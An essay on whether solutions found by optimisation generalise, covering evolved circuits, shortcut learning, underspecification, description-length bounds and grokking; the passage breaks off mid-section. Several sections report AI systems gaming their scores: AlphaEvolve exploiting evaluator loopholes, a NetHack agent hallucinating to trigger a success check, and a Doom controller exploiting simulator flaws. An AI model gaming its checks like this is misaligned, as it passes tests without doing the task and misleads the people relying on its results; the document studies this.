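# Do solutions found by optimisation generalise, or do they only fit the cases they were trained on?

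## Fitting a case and learning a rule

An optimiser takes a candidate, such as a circuit, a program or the settings of a neural network, changes it, scores the new version on a set of cases, and keeps the changes that raise the score. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates which direction to move each adjustable number in the network to lower the error, then moves them all a small step. Evolutionary search makes many altered copies and builds the next round from those that score best. The candidate the optimiser ends with is the *solution*. Each case is an *instance*, such as one list of items to pack or one exam question.

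A solution *generalises* if it works on instances that were not used in the optimisation. People who run optimisers usually want this, since they often already have the answers to the training instances. They may get a *rule*, a procedure that gives the right answer for every input in a stated range, or they may get something that fits the training instances and little else.

### What the optimiser works from

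An optimiser works from a score that somebody has to define. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs, the user supplies an evaluator, which is code that runs each candidate program and returns a score. The user's intentions affect the search only as far as the score reflects them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and sometimes got programs that raised the score through a loophole. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked only at separate points a condition that had to hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive. A function that dips below zero between those points scores as well as a valid one.

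Suppose the scorer is flawless. The optimiser still gets scores on finitely many instances, and the notation that György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) use in *Beyond Statistical Learning* makes the limitation precise. Write $\ell(z,\theta)$ for the loss of solution $\theta$ on instance $z$, for example 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *training error* is the average loss over the $n$ training instances:

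$$L_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,\theta)$$

The instances come from a *distribution* $\mu$, a source that yields each kind of instance with a certain frequency. The *expected error* is the average loss over everything that source could yield:

$$L_\mu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}[\ell(z,\theta)]$$

The gap between the expected error and the training error is $L_\mu(\theta)-L_n(\theta)$. Practitioners cannot compute the expected error directly when $\mu$ is unknown, so they estimate it with a *held-out test*, a set of instances kept away from the optimiser.

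If someone chooses a solution before looking at the data, the gap between its training error and its error on new instances is typically no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or one percentage point with 10,000 instances. The gap can be larger for an optimiser's solution, because the optimiser searches a huge number of candidates for one with a low training error, and some candidates score well by luck. Learning theory has several ways of dealing with this, all of which assume something about the optimiser or the candidates it can reach.

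### Three meanings of "generalise"

The weakest form of generalisation is success on new instances from the same distribution as the training cases. It requires only a low expected error, which an ordinary held-out test measures.

A more demanding meaning of generalisation is success on instances from a changed distribution. *Tropical Attention* (2025) counts a model as generalising from $\mu$ to a new distribution $\nu$ when its error $L_\nu(\theta)$ stays comparable to $L_\mu(\theta)$. Success then depends on what changed. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) reports a program for least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear formula to data, that kept its speed advantage on problem sizes outside its training mix but missed the accuracy target once the tolerance tightened to $10^{-6}$. In *A2DEPT* (2026), a delivery-routing solver evolved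 on maps with clustered customers had a mean gap (lower is better) of 23.05% on clustered maps and 32.52% on maps with randomly placed customers. Some of that difference may come from random maps being harder for any solver, but we can't tell from these two figures alone.

The strictest meaning is success on every input in a range: every well-formed sum, or every whole number $n$. György and colleagues write this as a worst case over inputs $x$, with $y$ the correct answer:

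$$L^*(\theta)=\sup_{x}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell((x,y),\theta)\mid x\big]$$

Worst-case error is the highest expected error a system can have under any distribution of inputs, with the correct answers held fixed. A system that is right on 999,999 of a million equally likely inputs has an expected error of one in a million but a worst-case error of 1. György and colleagues argue that deductive reasoning needs the worst-case standard, and that training for a good average does not ensure that a system meets it.

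Testing cannot establish that a solution works across an infinite range of cases, so that requires a proof. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in two modes. In "search mode" it looked for one object of a fixed size, while in "generalizer mode" it looked for a program that works for any $n$, scored on a spread of values. Generalizer mode produced constructions of Kakeya sets (sets in a finite space that contain a line in every direction) for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The confidence that one such construction works for all those primes came from a separate AI-written proof, which another system translated into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The scores alone would have been weak evidence, because in a related experiment AlphaEvolve slightly beat a published construction by using tricks that happen to work well for small primes.

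### Five points and three solutions

Suppose the task is to square whole numbers and the optimiser gets five instances, $x=0,1,2,3,4$, with the answers 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. At least three solutions have zero training error.

| Solution | Errors on x = 0 to 4 | Output at x = 5 | Output at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of the five pairs | 0 | none | none |
| $x^2$ | 0 | 25 | 36 |
| $x^2+x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)$ | 0 | 145 | 756 |

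The long product is zero at all five training points because one of its factors is zero at each. At $x=5$ it equals $5\cdot4\cdot3\cdot2\cdot1=120$, so the output is $25+120=145$. Multiplying the product by a constant $c$ leaves the training score perfect and makes the output at 5 equal to $25+120c$, which can be any number. The training score therefore gives no reason to prefer 25. Adding $x=5$ to the training set only moves the problem to $x=6$, because a product with one more factor is zero at all six training points but not at $x=6$.

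Outside knowledge can single out one of the rules that fit the data. Exactly one polynomial of degree four or less passes through the five points, so anyone who knows that the answer has such a degree can work out its value at every $x$. Theorists have similarly asked whether a rule learned on short text strings holds at every length. If the true rule has a description below a known size, there are only finitely many candidates, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) explains that the learner needs training strings long enough to tell them apart. But *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) points out that the necessary length may be impractically large.

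A preference can also break the tie without ruling anything out. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fits a polynomial with many high powers to data that lie on a straight line. Countless settings of the polynomial fit the data perfectly. With a penalty that grows with the power, the optimiser returns the straight line, because it has the smallest penalty of the settings that fit.

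### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some such preference is unavoidable, as David Wolpert showed formally in his no-free-lunch theorem, published in the 1990s. If every way the unseen instances could turn out is equally likely, no learning method does better on them, on average, than random guessing.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. A bowl of oats has three yes-or-no features, which makes eight possible bowls, and each bowl is either tasty or not. A learner has tasted six, so there are four possible combinations of labels for the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both labels right in one combination, one right in two combinations and none right in the last, so its average error across the four is 1/2. With $k$ possible labels, the average error is $(k-1)/k$, as given by Lattimore and Hutter (2011) in *No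 Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*.

The result depends entirely on the assumption "equally likely". Lattimore and Hutter note that under the same assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as probable as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the assumption amounts to declaring learning impossible from the outset. They think the theorem still shows that any procedure for drawing conclusions from data alone must have some built-in bias. There is also direct evidence that the world is not like the theorem's average. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) compressed the labels of real datasets well below their raw size, which is almost impossible with labels drawn at random.

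So trained systems can succeed despite the theorem, depending on whether the optimiser's preferences suit the problems people actually have and on which instances it is trained on. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of labelling the sixteen four-digit binary strings by their first digit. If the training set is the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest solution that fits is "always answer 0", which is wrong on the other eight. If the training strings are chosen at random, an optimiser with the same preference for simplicity will very likely find the rule.

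### When one instance is enough

A solution does not always need to generalise. A driver who needs today's route wants a short path through today's addresses, even if that path is useless tomorrow. But a firm that wants a program to plan routes every morning needs one that also works on new sets of addresses.

Mathematics has many one-off tasks. One is improving the record for the kissing number in a given dimension, which is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in dimension 11, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, and a group of AI agents building on one another's results then reached 604. Each record is a single list of points, which can be checked by confirming in exact arithmetic that every pair is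 far enough apart. The check does not depend on how the list was found. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* (2026) relied heavily on an AI coding assistant, but states that its bounds "do not depend on trusting the assistant", because anyone can check the published certificates.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps training a language model on one problem, rewarding its best attempt over its average, and makes no effort to have it solve anything else. On a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets, the method produced a step function that lowers the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The method was also used to write fast programs for graphics chips. The language model can be discarded after the run, but the programs it writes must be correct on new inputs that were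 not scored during training.

### Overfitting and brittleness

A solution *overfits* when it scores better on the training instances than on new ones from the same distribution, which is a positive gap in the formulas above. A solution is *brittle* when it fails after a small change to the input that should not defeat a system that has learned the rule. A solution can be brittle without overfitting, though people often confuse the two.

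Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network trained to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, where the top-left pixel of every training photo happens to be red. One solution that fits is "answer correctly if that pixel is red, and swap the answers if it is yellow". Held-out photos from the same source also have the red pixel, so the solution does as well on them as on the training photos. If that pixel is yellow instead, every answer is wrong. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody expects a real network to fail in quite this way, but they argue that the theory of same-distribution learning does not explain why it wouldn't. They prove that a solution that depends on few features will carry over to a changed distribution if the features it uses and those that really matter keep the same joint distribution. The guarantee does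 not cover the pixel solution because it uses a feature that changed.

Real systems show a milder form of the problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) begins with a textbook model of an epidemic. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. For example, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ both give growth of 0.2 a day, but in the full model about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. Holding back some of the early days as a test would not reveal which pair of values is right.

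D'Amour and colleagues then built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, each using a different selection from sets of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The predictors had similar scores on held-out British participants. Their scores on participants classed as non-British varied widely and were only weakly correlated with their British scores (a rank correlation of 0.135). A different population is a much bigger change than one pixel, so this is a failure under a changed distribution more than brittleness in the strict sense. It still shows that solutions with matching held-out scores can behave very differently on other data. For the same reason, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argues that same-distribution tests cannot distinguish an intended solution from one that relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not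 what makes it right.

Wilson describes models that fit even randomly corrupted training labels perfectly, which is overfitting by definition, but still do reasonably well on new cases.

### Three views of what to expect

Views differ on what optimisers tend to find when a narrow solution and a general rule score equally well in training. On the narrow-solution view, an optimiser finds whatever raises the score on the training instances, which usually fails when the input changes. On the general-rule view, optimisation can find the rule itself, because training favours simple solutions among those that fit and the rule is often the simplest. On the partial-rules view, a trained system holds many rules of thumb, each right on part of the input range, so it generalises to some inputs and fails on others.

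## The view that optimisers settle for narrow solutions

As the squaring example showed, a solution that works only on the training instances can get as high a training score as a general rule. Any test bed, meaning the particular machine, simulator or dataset on which candidates are scored, has many regularities besides the one the user has in mind. For example, the chip may sit at a certain temperature, or most of the photos of cows may show grass. Each of these can raise the score, so people who hold the narrow-solution view think the optimiser will probably build some of them into the solution unless something prevents it.

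An optimiser that works in small steps is more likely to settle for a narrow solution. A cue that is right slightly more often than chance raises the score at once, so the optimiser keeps it and builds on it. A rule that works only when all its parts are in place may not raise the score until then. The same argument applies to game agents that fail when the picture on the screen shifts, and to packing programs evolved on one kind of list.

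### Thompson's circuit

In the best-known example, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) ran an evolutionary search on a real chip instead of a simulated one. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of a 64 by 64 grid. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, combine them and pass on the result. Each candidate in the search was a string of 1,800 bits that configured the whole corner.

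The task was to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by timing the incoming wave, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

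The search started from 50 random strings. To score a string, the computer loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. With $i_t$ for the reading on burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ for the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts, the score was

$$\text{fitness}=\frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1}i_t-k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}}i_t\,\right|$$

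The score therefore rises with the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. When the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ were both set to 1, the search got stuck on circuits that copied their input to their output. Thompson then chose nearly equal values that gave such circuits a score of zero.

The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with the best string expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. Two parents exchanged segments with probability 0.7, and each new string had an average of 2.7 random changes. No circuit in the first generation could do the task even partly. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. The run reached generation 5,000 after two to three weeks, and Thompson took the best circuit from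 that generation as the final one.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether performance fell. Only 32 cells had to be left alone. Some of them had no connected path to the output. Fixing one such cell badly degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Later tests showed that the cells lay along signal paths whose delays were crucial to the circuit, and that changing those delays in a simulation had a similar effect to interfering with the cells.

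No one yet fully understands how the circuit kept time. Its internal activity died away within about 20 nanoseconds of the start of each pulse, yet the output correctly reflected the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending. A digital simulation of the same wiring could not do the task, and neither could a copy built from separate small chips. The timing therefore seems to come from some physical property of the FPGA that the logic diagram leaves out. The narrow-solution view predicts that an optimiser will use this kind of regularity.

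During the search the chip's case stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0°C, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone had the opposite fault, rising when it should have stayed at 0 volts. The winning string's fitness fell by about 7% when it was loaded into another region of the same chip. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

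This is brittleness, since a tone detector should work in any corner of a chip. But the damage was fairly mild, and the circuit generalised well across frequencies. The search had used only two, but when Thompson tried others between 0.625 and 31.25 kHz, the output was a steady 5 volts from 4.5 kHz upwards and a steady 0 volts from 1.6 kHz downwards. The score had rewarded neither this breadth nor the circuit's sensitivity to temperature and location.

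A more recent experiment had a worse result. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern FPGA, scoring circuits by the number of pulses they produced in one second. The winning circuit's pulses came at irregular intervals, which a count over a whole second does not penalise. On two other chips of the same model the circuit had no measurable output, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, though it recovered when the chip cooled. By comparison, an oscillator that Whitley and colleagues designed themselves ran on all four chips they loaded it onto, at frequencies between 9.4 and 9.9 MHz. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports that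 evolution also produced a new tone discriminator, Thompson's original task, on newer hardware.

### Evolving under varied conditions

Thompson thought that testing circuits under varied conditions could make it "easier for evolution to generalise than to specialise". The 1996 paper proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and run at a range of supply voltages. A circuit that depended on the delays in one chip would then lose points on the others.

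Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, tried a smaller version, resuming the search from the final population of the tone experiment but with five chips kept at the limits of the conditions in which the circuit was supposed to work. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases.

Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, again scored circuits under a range of conditions, but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuits could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and a digital simulator reproduced the circuit's behaviour exactly, which no simulation had done for the first circuit. So the new circuit worked by ordinary digital logic, which carries over from chip to chip, although nothing in the set-up required it to. The range of conditions and the clock were both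 new since the first experiment, so the clock may be part of the reason. With a reliable way to measure time, the circuit had less to gain from the chip's physical quirks.

Someone who holds the narrow-solution view can reply that the optimiser again fitted its test bed, which now included several chips. I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it concedes much of the view.

If testing on a few deliberately different chips is enough to push the search towards ordinary logic, then how narrow a solution is depends on what the test bed holds constant, and the user can often change that.

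Varying the training instances does not always work, though. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, using only part of the table of correct answers. They got no general solutions, even when they drew a new part of the table in every generation. One likely reason is that each entry in a multiplication table carries its own information, so a circuit can improve on some entries without improving on the others.

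### Quirks of simulated worlds

Software test beds have quirks too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them from the researchers involved. In one, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character in the dungeon game NetHack who lives somewhere on levels 4 to 9. The agent had an unprecedented success rate of 40%, but it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which makes the player's character hallucinate, so that every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance. Often a nearby monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code recorded a success because it checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent.

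Earlier methods had not found this loophole in the same game. The researchers attribute this to their agent exploring more effectively and so reaching rarer parts of the game. If that is right, a better optimiser can make the problem worse, because it finds quirks that a weaker one would miss.

The NetHack agent benefited from a flaw in the scoring. In another case in the collection, the scoring was sound but the simulated world was slightly inaccurate. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation to survive fireballs. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing, and even made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks don't work in the real game. In the imitation's most predictable setting, the controller survived for an average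 of 2,086 time steps, but it lasted only 193 in the real game, slightly less than a player pressing buttons at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the imitation more random, which made the tricks less reliable. Survival fell to 918 time steps in the imitation but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

Dharna and colleagues argue that agents use any quirk of their world just as they would its intended features. Their cases show that this happens in many kinds of system, but they chose the cases for being surprising, so the cases don't show how often optimisation produces such solutions.

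### Shortcuts in neural networks

Most neural networks learn from a fixed dataset, so the quirks they can exploit are patterns in the data. Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave this problem its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In their account, a shortcut requires both data in which an unintended cue predicts the answer and a learner that will use any predictive cue. A network trained to tell cows from camels only has to separate the two sets of photos. If the presence of grass separates them well enough, training does little to make the network learn what a cow looks like.

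An earlier paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019), measured reliance on one such cue, texture. People and networks were asked to name the object in images whose shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard image network of the period, chose it about 22% of the time. The figure rose to about 81% when the same kind of network was trained on images with scrambled textures. This suggests that the network could learn to use shape but didn't need to rely on it to score well on ordinary photos.

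These results are for networks from the late 2010s. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their much larger network chose the shape 87% of the time. That is close to the human figure, but a network that prefers shape on this test may still use other shortcuts.

A similar example comes from natural language inference, where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems were answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This shortcut fails on "The judge was thanked by the pilot", which does not imply "The judge thanked the pilot". But it usually works in MNLI, a standard training set for the task, where the researchers found 2,158 examples that fit the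 shortcut and only 261 that contradict it.

The HANS test checks whether a model takes a shortcut, judging that one sentence implies another whenever the first contains all the words of the second. Its 30,000 sentence pairs, made from templates, cover this word-overlap shortcut and two more specific versions, in which the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, or a complete grammatical unit within it. Each version of the shortcut gives the right answer on half of its pairs. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on MNLI's own test after training on MNLI. On HANS, it scored at least 95% on the pairs where the shortcut works. On the pairs where the shortcut fails, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three versions, when guessing would have given 50%. These scores are strong evidence that BERT was following something close to the shortcut, since a model that was merely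 confused by the odd sentences would do about as well as guessing.

Later models did better on the hard pairs. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that using larger models with more pre-training, and training longer on the task, improved results. They traced the gains to the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. When they removed such examples, performance on the hard pairs dropped. So the better models still needed some evidence against the shortcut, but much less of it.

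### Equal scores, different solutions

D'Amour and colleagues, who built the eye-pressure predictors, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many solutions that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. To look for this problem, they trained the same network several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. They then ran stress tests on the trained networks, using deliberately altered inputs.

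Fifty copies of ResNet-50, trained with different random seeds, had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test photos, about 76%. On pixelated versions of the photos, their accuracies varied more than ten times as much. Networks that detect eye disease from retinal photographs were also trained with different seeds, and their results varied little on images from familiar cameras but more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

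McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) found an even larger spread in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, again changing only the seed. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's own test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

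Held-out scores are still informative when models differ in more than their random seed. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues compared many image models and found that those that scored higher on the original distribution usually also scored higher on changed distributions, though this did not hold for some kinds of change. Choosing the model with the best held-out score is therefore often sensible, but the scores are little help in choosing between models that score nearly the same.

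Underspecification also shows that the argument for the narrow-solution view is incomplete. If a narrow solution and a general one score equally well, the score cannot explain why an optimiser would end with the narrow one. To conclude that optimisers usually end with narrow solutions, one must also assume that these are more numerous than general ones, or easier to reach in small steps. The results from the 100 copies of BERT are consistent with that assumption, since even the best copy got a third of the swapped pairs wrong. But the assumption depends on the optimiser and its training data, and could be false for others.

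## The view that optimisation can find the general rule

A network with enough room to memorise its training set can still do well on new cases, which suggests that narrow solutions are not always easier to reach. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave random labels to the training photos in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes such as cats and trucks. A small version of the image network Inception, with about 1.6 million adjustable numbers, still reached 100% accuracy on the training photos, but scored 9.78% on test photos, about what guessing gives with ten classes. A larger version fitted 95% of a million random labels from 1,000 classes. When the small version was trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, it again reached 100% in training but scored about 86% on the test photos.

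So the network had room for a lookup table both times, and its capacity alone explains neither result. *Weight decay*, a common safeguard against overfitting, pulls a network's numbers towards zero throughout training. It does not explain the results either, because switching it on raised the test score only from 85.75% to 86.03%. The design of the network mattered far more. A plain network of about the same size also fitted the true labels perfectly, but it got only 52% of the test photos right. Many solutions fit the training photos perfectly, so training must tend to reach different ones in the two networks.

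### Short descriptions

People who hold the general-rule view think that training favours simple solutions, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. A lookup table needs a new entry for every training instance, while a rule stays the same length however many instances it covers. A short rule can fit true labels because they follow a pattern, but random labels have no pattern, so only a table will fit them.

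Wilson gives this argument in its current form, and supports it with a bound that goes back decades. Choose a language for describing solutions before seeing the data, and let $K$ be the number of bits in the description of solution $\theta$. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $n$ training instances, the following holds for all solutions at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$L_\mu(\theta)\le L_n(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

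The proof starts with a single solution fixed in advance. The chance that its expected error exceeds its training error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. An optimiser chooses among many solutions, so the bound must hold for all of them at once. Each solution with a $K$-bit description therefore gets a share $\delta 2^{-K}$ of the total failure probability $\delta$. These shares add up to at most $\delta$ if no description is the beginning of another. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}=\delta 2^{-K}$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the square root.

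With 10,000 training instances and $\delta=0.05$, the bound works out as follows.

| Solution | Bits ($K$) | Largest gap between expected and training error |
|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 100 | 0.06 |
| Longer rule | 1,000 | 0.19 |
| Table of 10,000 yes-or-no answers | 10,000 | 0.59 |

For the short rule, the fraction under the root is $(69.3+3.0)/20{,}000\approx0.0036$. The guarantee for the table is useless, because random guessing gets only half of yes-or-no questions wrong.

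To apply the bound, researchers train a network, compress it and count the bits in the file. Wilson cites one such result for a network with millions of adjustable numbers. With 95% probability, the network's error rate on new CIFAR-10 photos is at most 16.6%, compared with 90% for guessing. No such guarantee is possible for a network that has memorised random labels, so the bound distinguishes Zhang and colleagues' two cases.

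Wilson also reports that, after training, larger networks often compress to smaller files than small ones do. One possible reason is that, as a network grows, a larger share of the settings that fit the data are "flat", meaning that small changes to them barely affect the loss, so they can be written with fewer digits. Wilson regards the full explanation as an open question.

### What a short description does not guarantee

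The bound covers only new instances from the same distribution as the training data. The red-pixel solution for cats and dogs has a very short description, probably much shorter than that of any rule for recognising cats. The word-overlap shortcut that BERT seemed to follow also has a very short description. Simplicity bias can therefore make shortcuts more likely, even though it makes lookup tables less likely.

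Another difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language. A 10,000-entry table has a short description in a language that gives it a one-letter name. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that no theorem connects the simplicity of a single model to good generalisation without a further assumption about the problem. They think this applies to the compression bounds too, since these are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to compress well in the chosen language. This seems right, but anyone can check the assumption after training by compressing the network. The 16.6% figure shows that the assumption held for CIFAR-10, but not why. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be how people collect and sort data.

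Some researchers have proposed that the optimiser hardly matters, because most solutions that fit the data generalise anyway. Wilson cites experiments in which people drew a network's numbers at random until they fitted the training set. The resulting networks did about as well on new cases as trained ones. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that this does not hold in general. They constructed a convex problem (one whose loss surface is a single bowl) with $n$ training instances and $6n$ adjustable numbers. With probability at least one half, every solution whose training loss is within about $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum does badly on new instances, and the excess loss does not shrink as the training set and the problem grow together.

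Learning is still possible on that problem. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one or a few instances at a time, finds good solutions. So does minimising the training loss plus a penalty on large parameter values. Neither method fits the training data as closely as possible. Ordinary gradient descent overfits if it runs for long enough.

Burla and Livni built their problem as a worst case, and they point out that it doesn't show how common such problems are. It is consistent with the description-length bound, which implies that none of the failing solutions has a short description. But it rules out the claim that fitting the data is enough for generalisation. For the general-rule view to be right about a task, some short solution must fit the data, and the optimiser must find it.

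### Grokking

Tasks with a known rule make it easier to check whether an optimiser has found it. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half the entries in the table for division modulo 97. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

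The network got nearly all of its training entries right within 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, it showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues called this late jump *grokking*. Anyone who stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised its half of the table.

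The network took much longer to generalise when it trained on less data. On a related task, combining rearrangements of five objects, it needed 40–50% more steps for each percentage point of the table removed from training, when it was training on about 25–30% of the table. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training method. On some tables, such as the one for $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the network never generalised within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

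By contrast, Miller and Thomson failed to evolve a general three-bit multiplier from part of its table. The tasks differ, but in both the optimiser had to fill in missing entries of an arithmetic table. Success evidently depends on the optimiser and what it is building, as well as on the data.

### A network that adds modulo 113

A late jump in the test score suggests the network has found a rule, but doesn't show what the rule is. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined a network's internal computations to identify its rule. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

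The network first represents each number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where the frequency $w$ is $2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and adding 113 to $a$ brings the point back to where it started. The network mainly uses five frequencies, with $k=14$, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Its middle layers then multiply the waves for $a$ and $b$ and combine the products, using identities from school trigonometry:

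$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

This amounts to rotating the point for $a$ around the circle by the angle for $b$, so the network computes the position of the sum rather than looking it up.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer $c$ from 0 to 112 a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

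A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. If $a=100$ and $b=50$, the sum is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. For $c=37$ the angle is $113w=2\pi k$, or $k$ full turns, so the right answer gets the top score at every frequency.

One frequency would leave very little margin for error. At $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network adds up the scores from all five frequencies. If the frequencies count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the answer that is off by 8 gets about 1.4, because some of the other frequencies give it much lower scores.

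Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, so whatever else the network was computing had slightly hindered it. This is good evidence that the network does work this way and that the waves are not incidental.

Transformers can use circles to do the task in more than one way, however. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned modular addition by one of two methods, called "Clock" and "Pizza". An optimiser can therefore find a general rule that differs from the one a person would write down.

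### When the rule formed

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the output, and the training loss with those frequencies removed.

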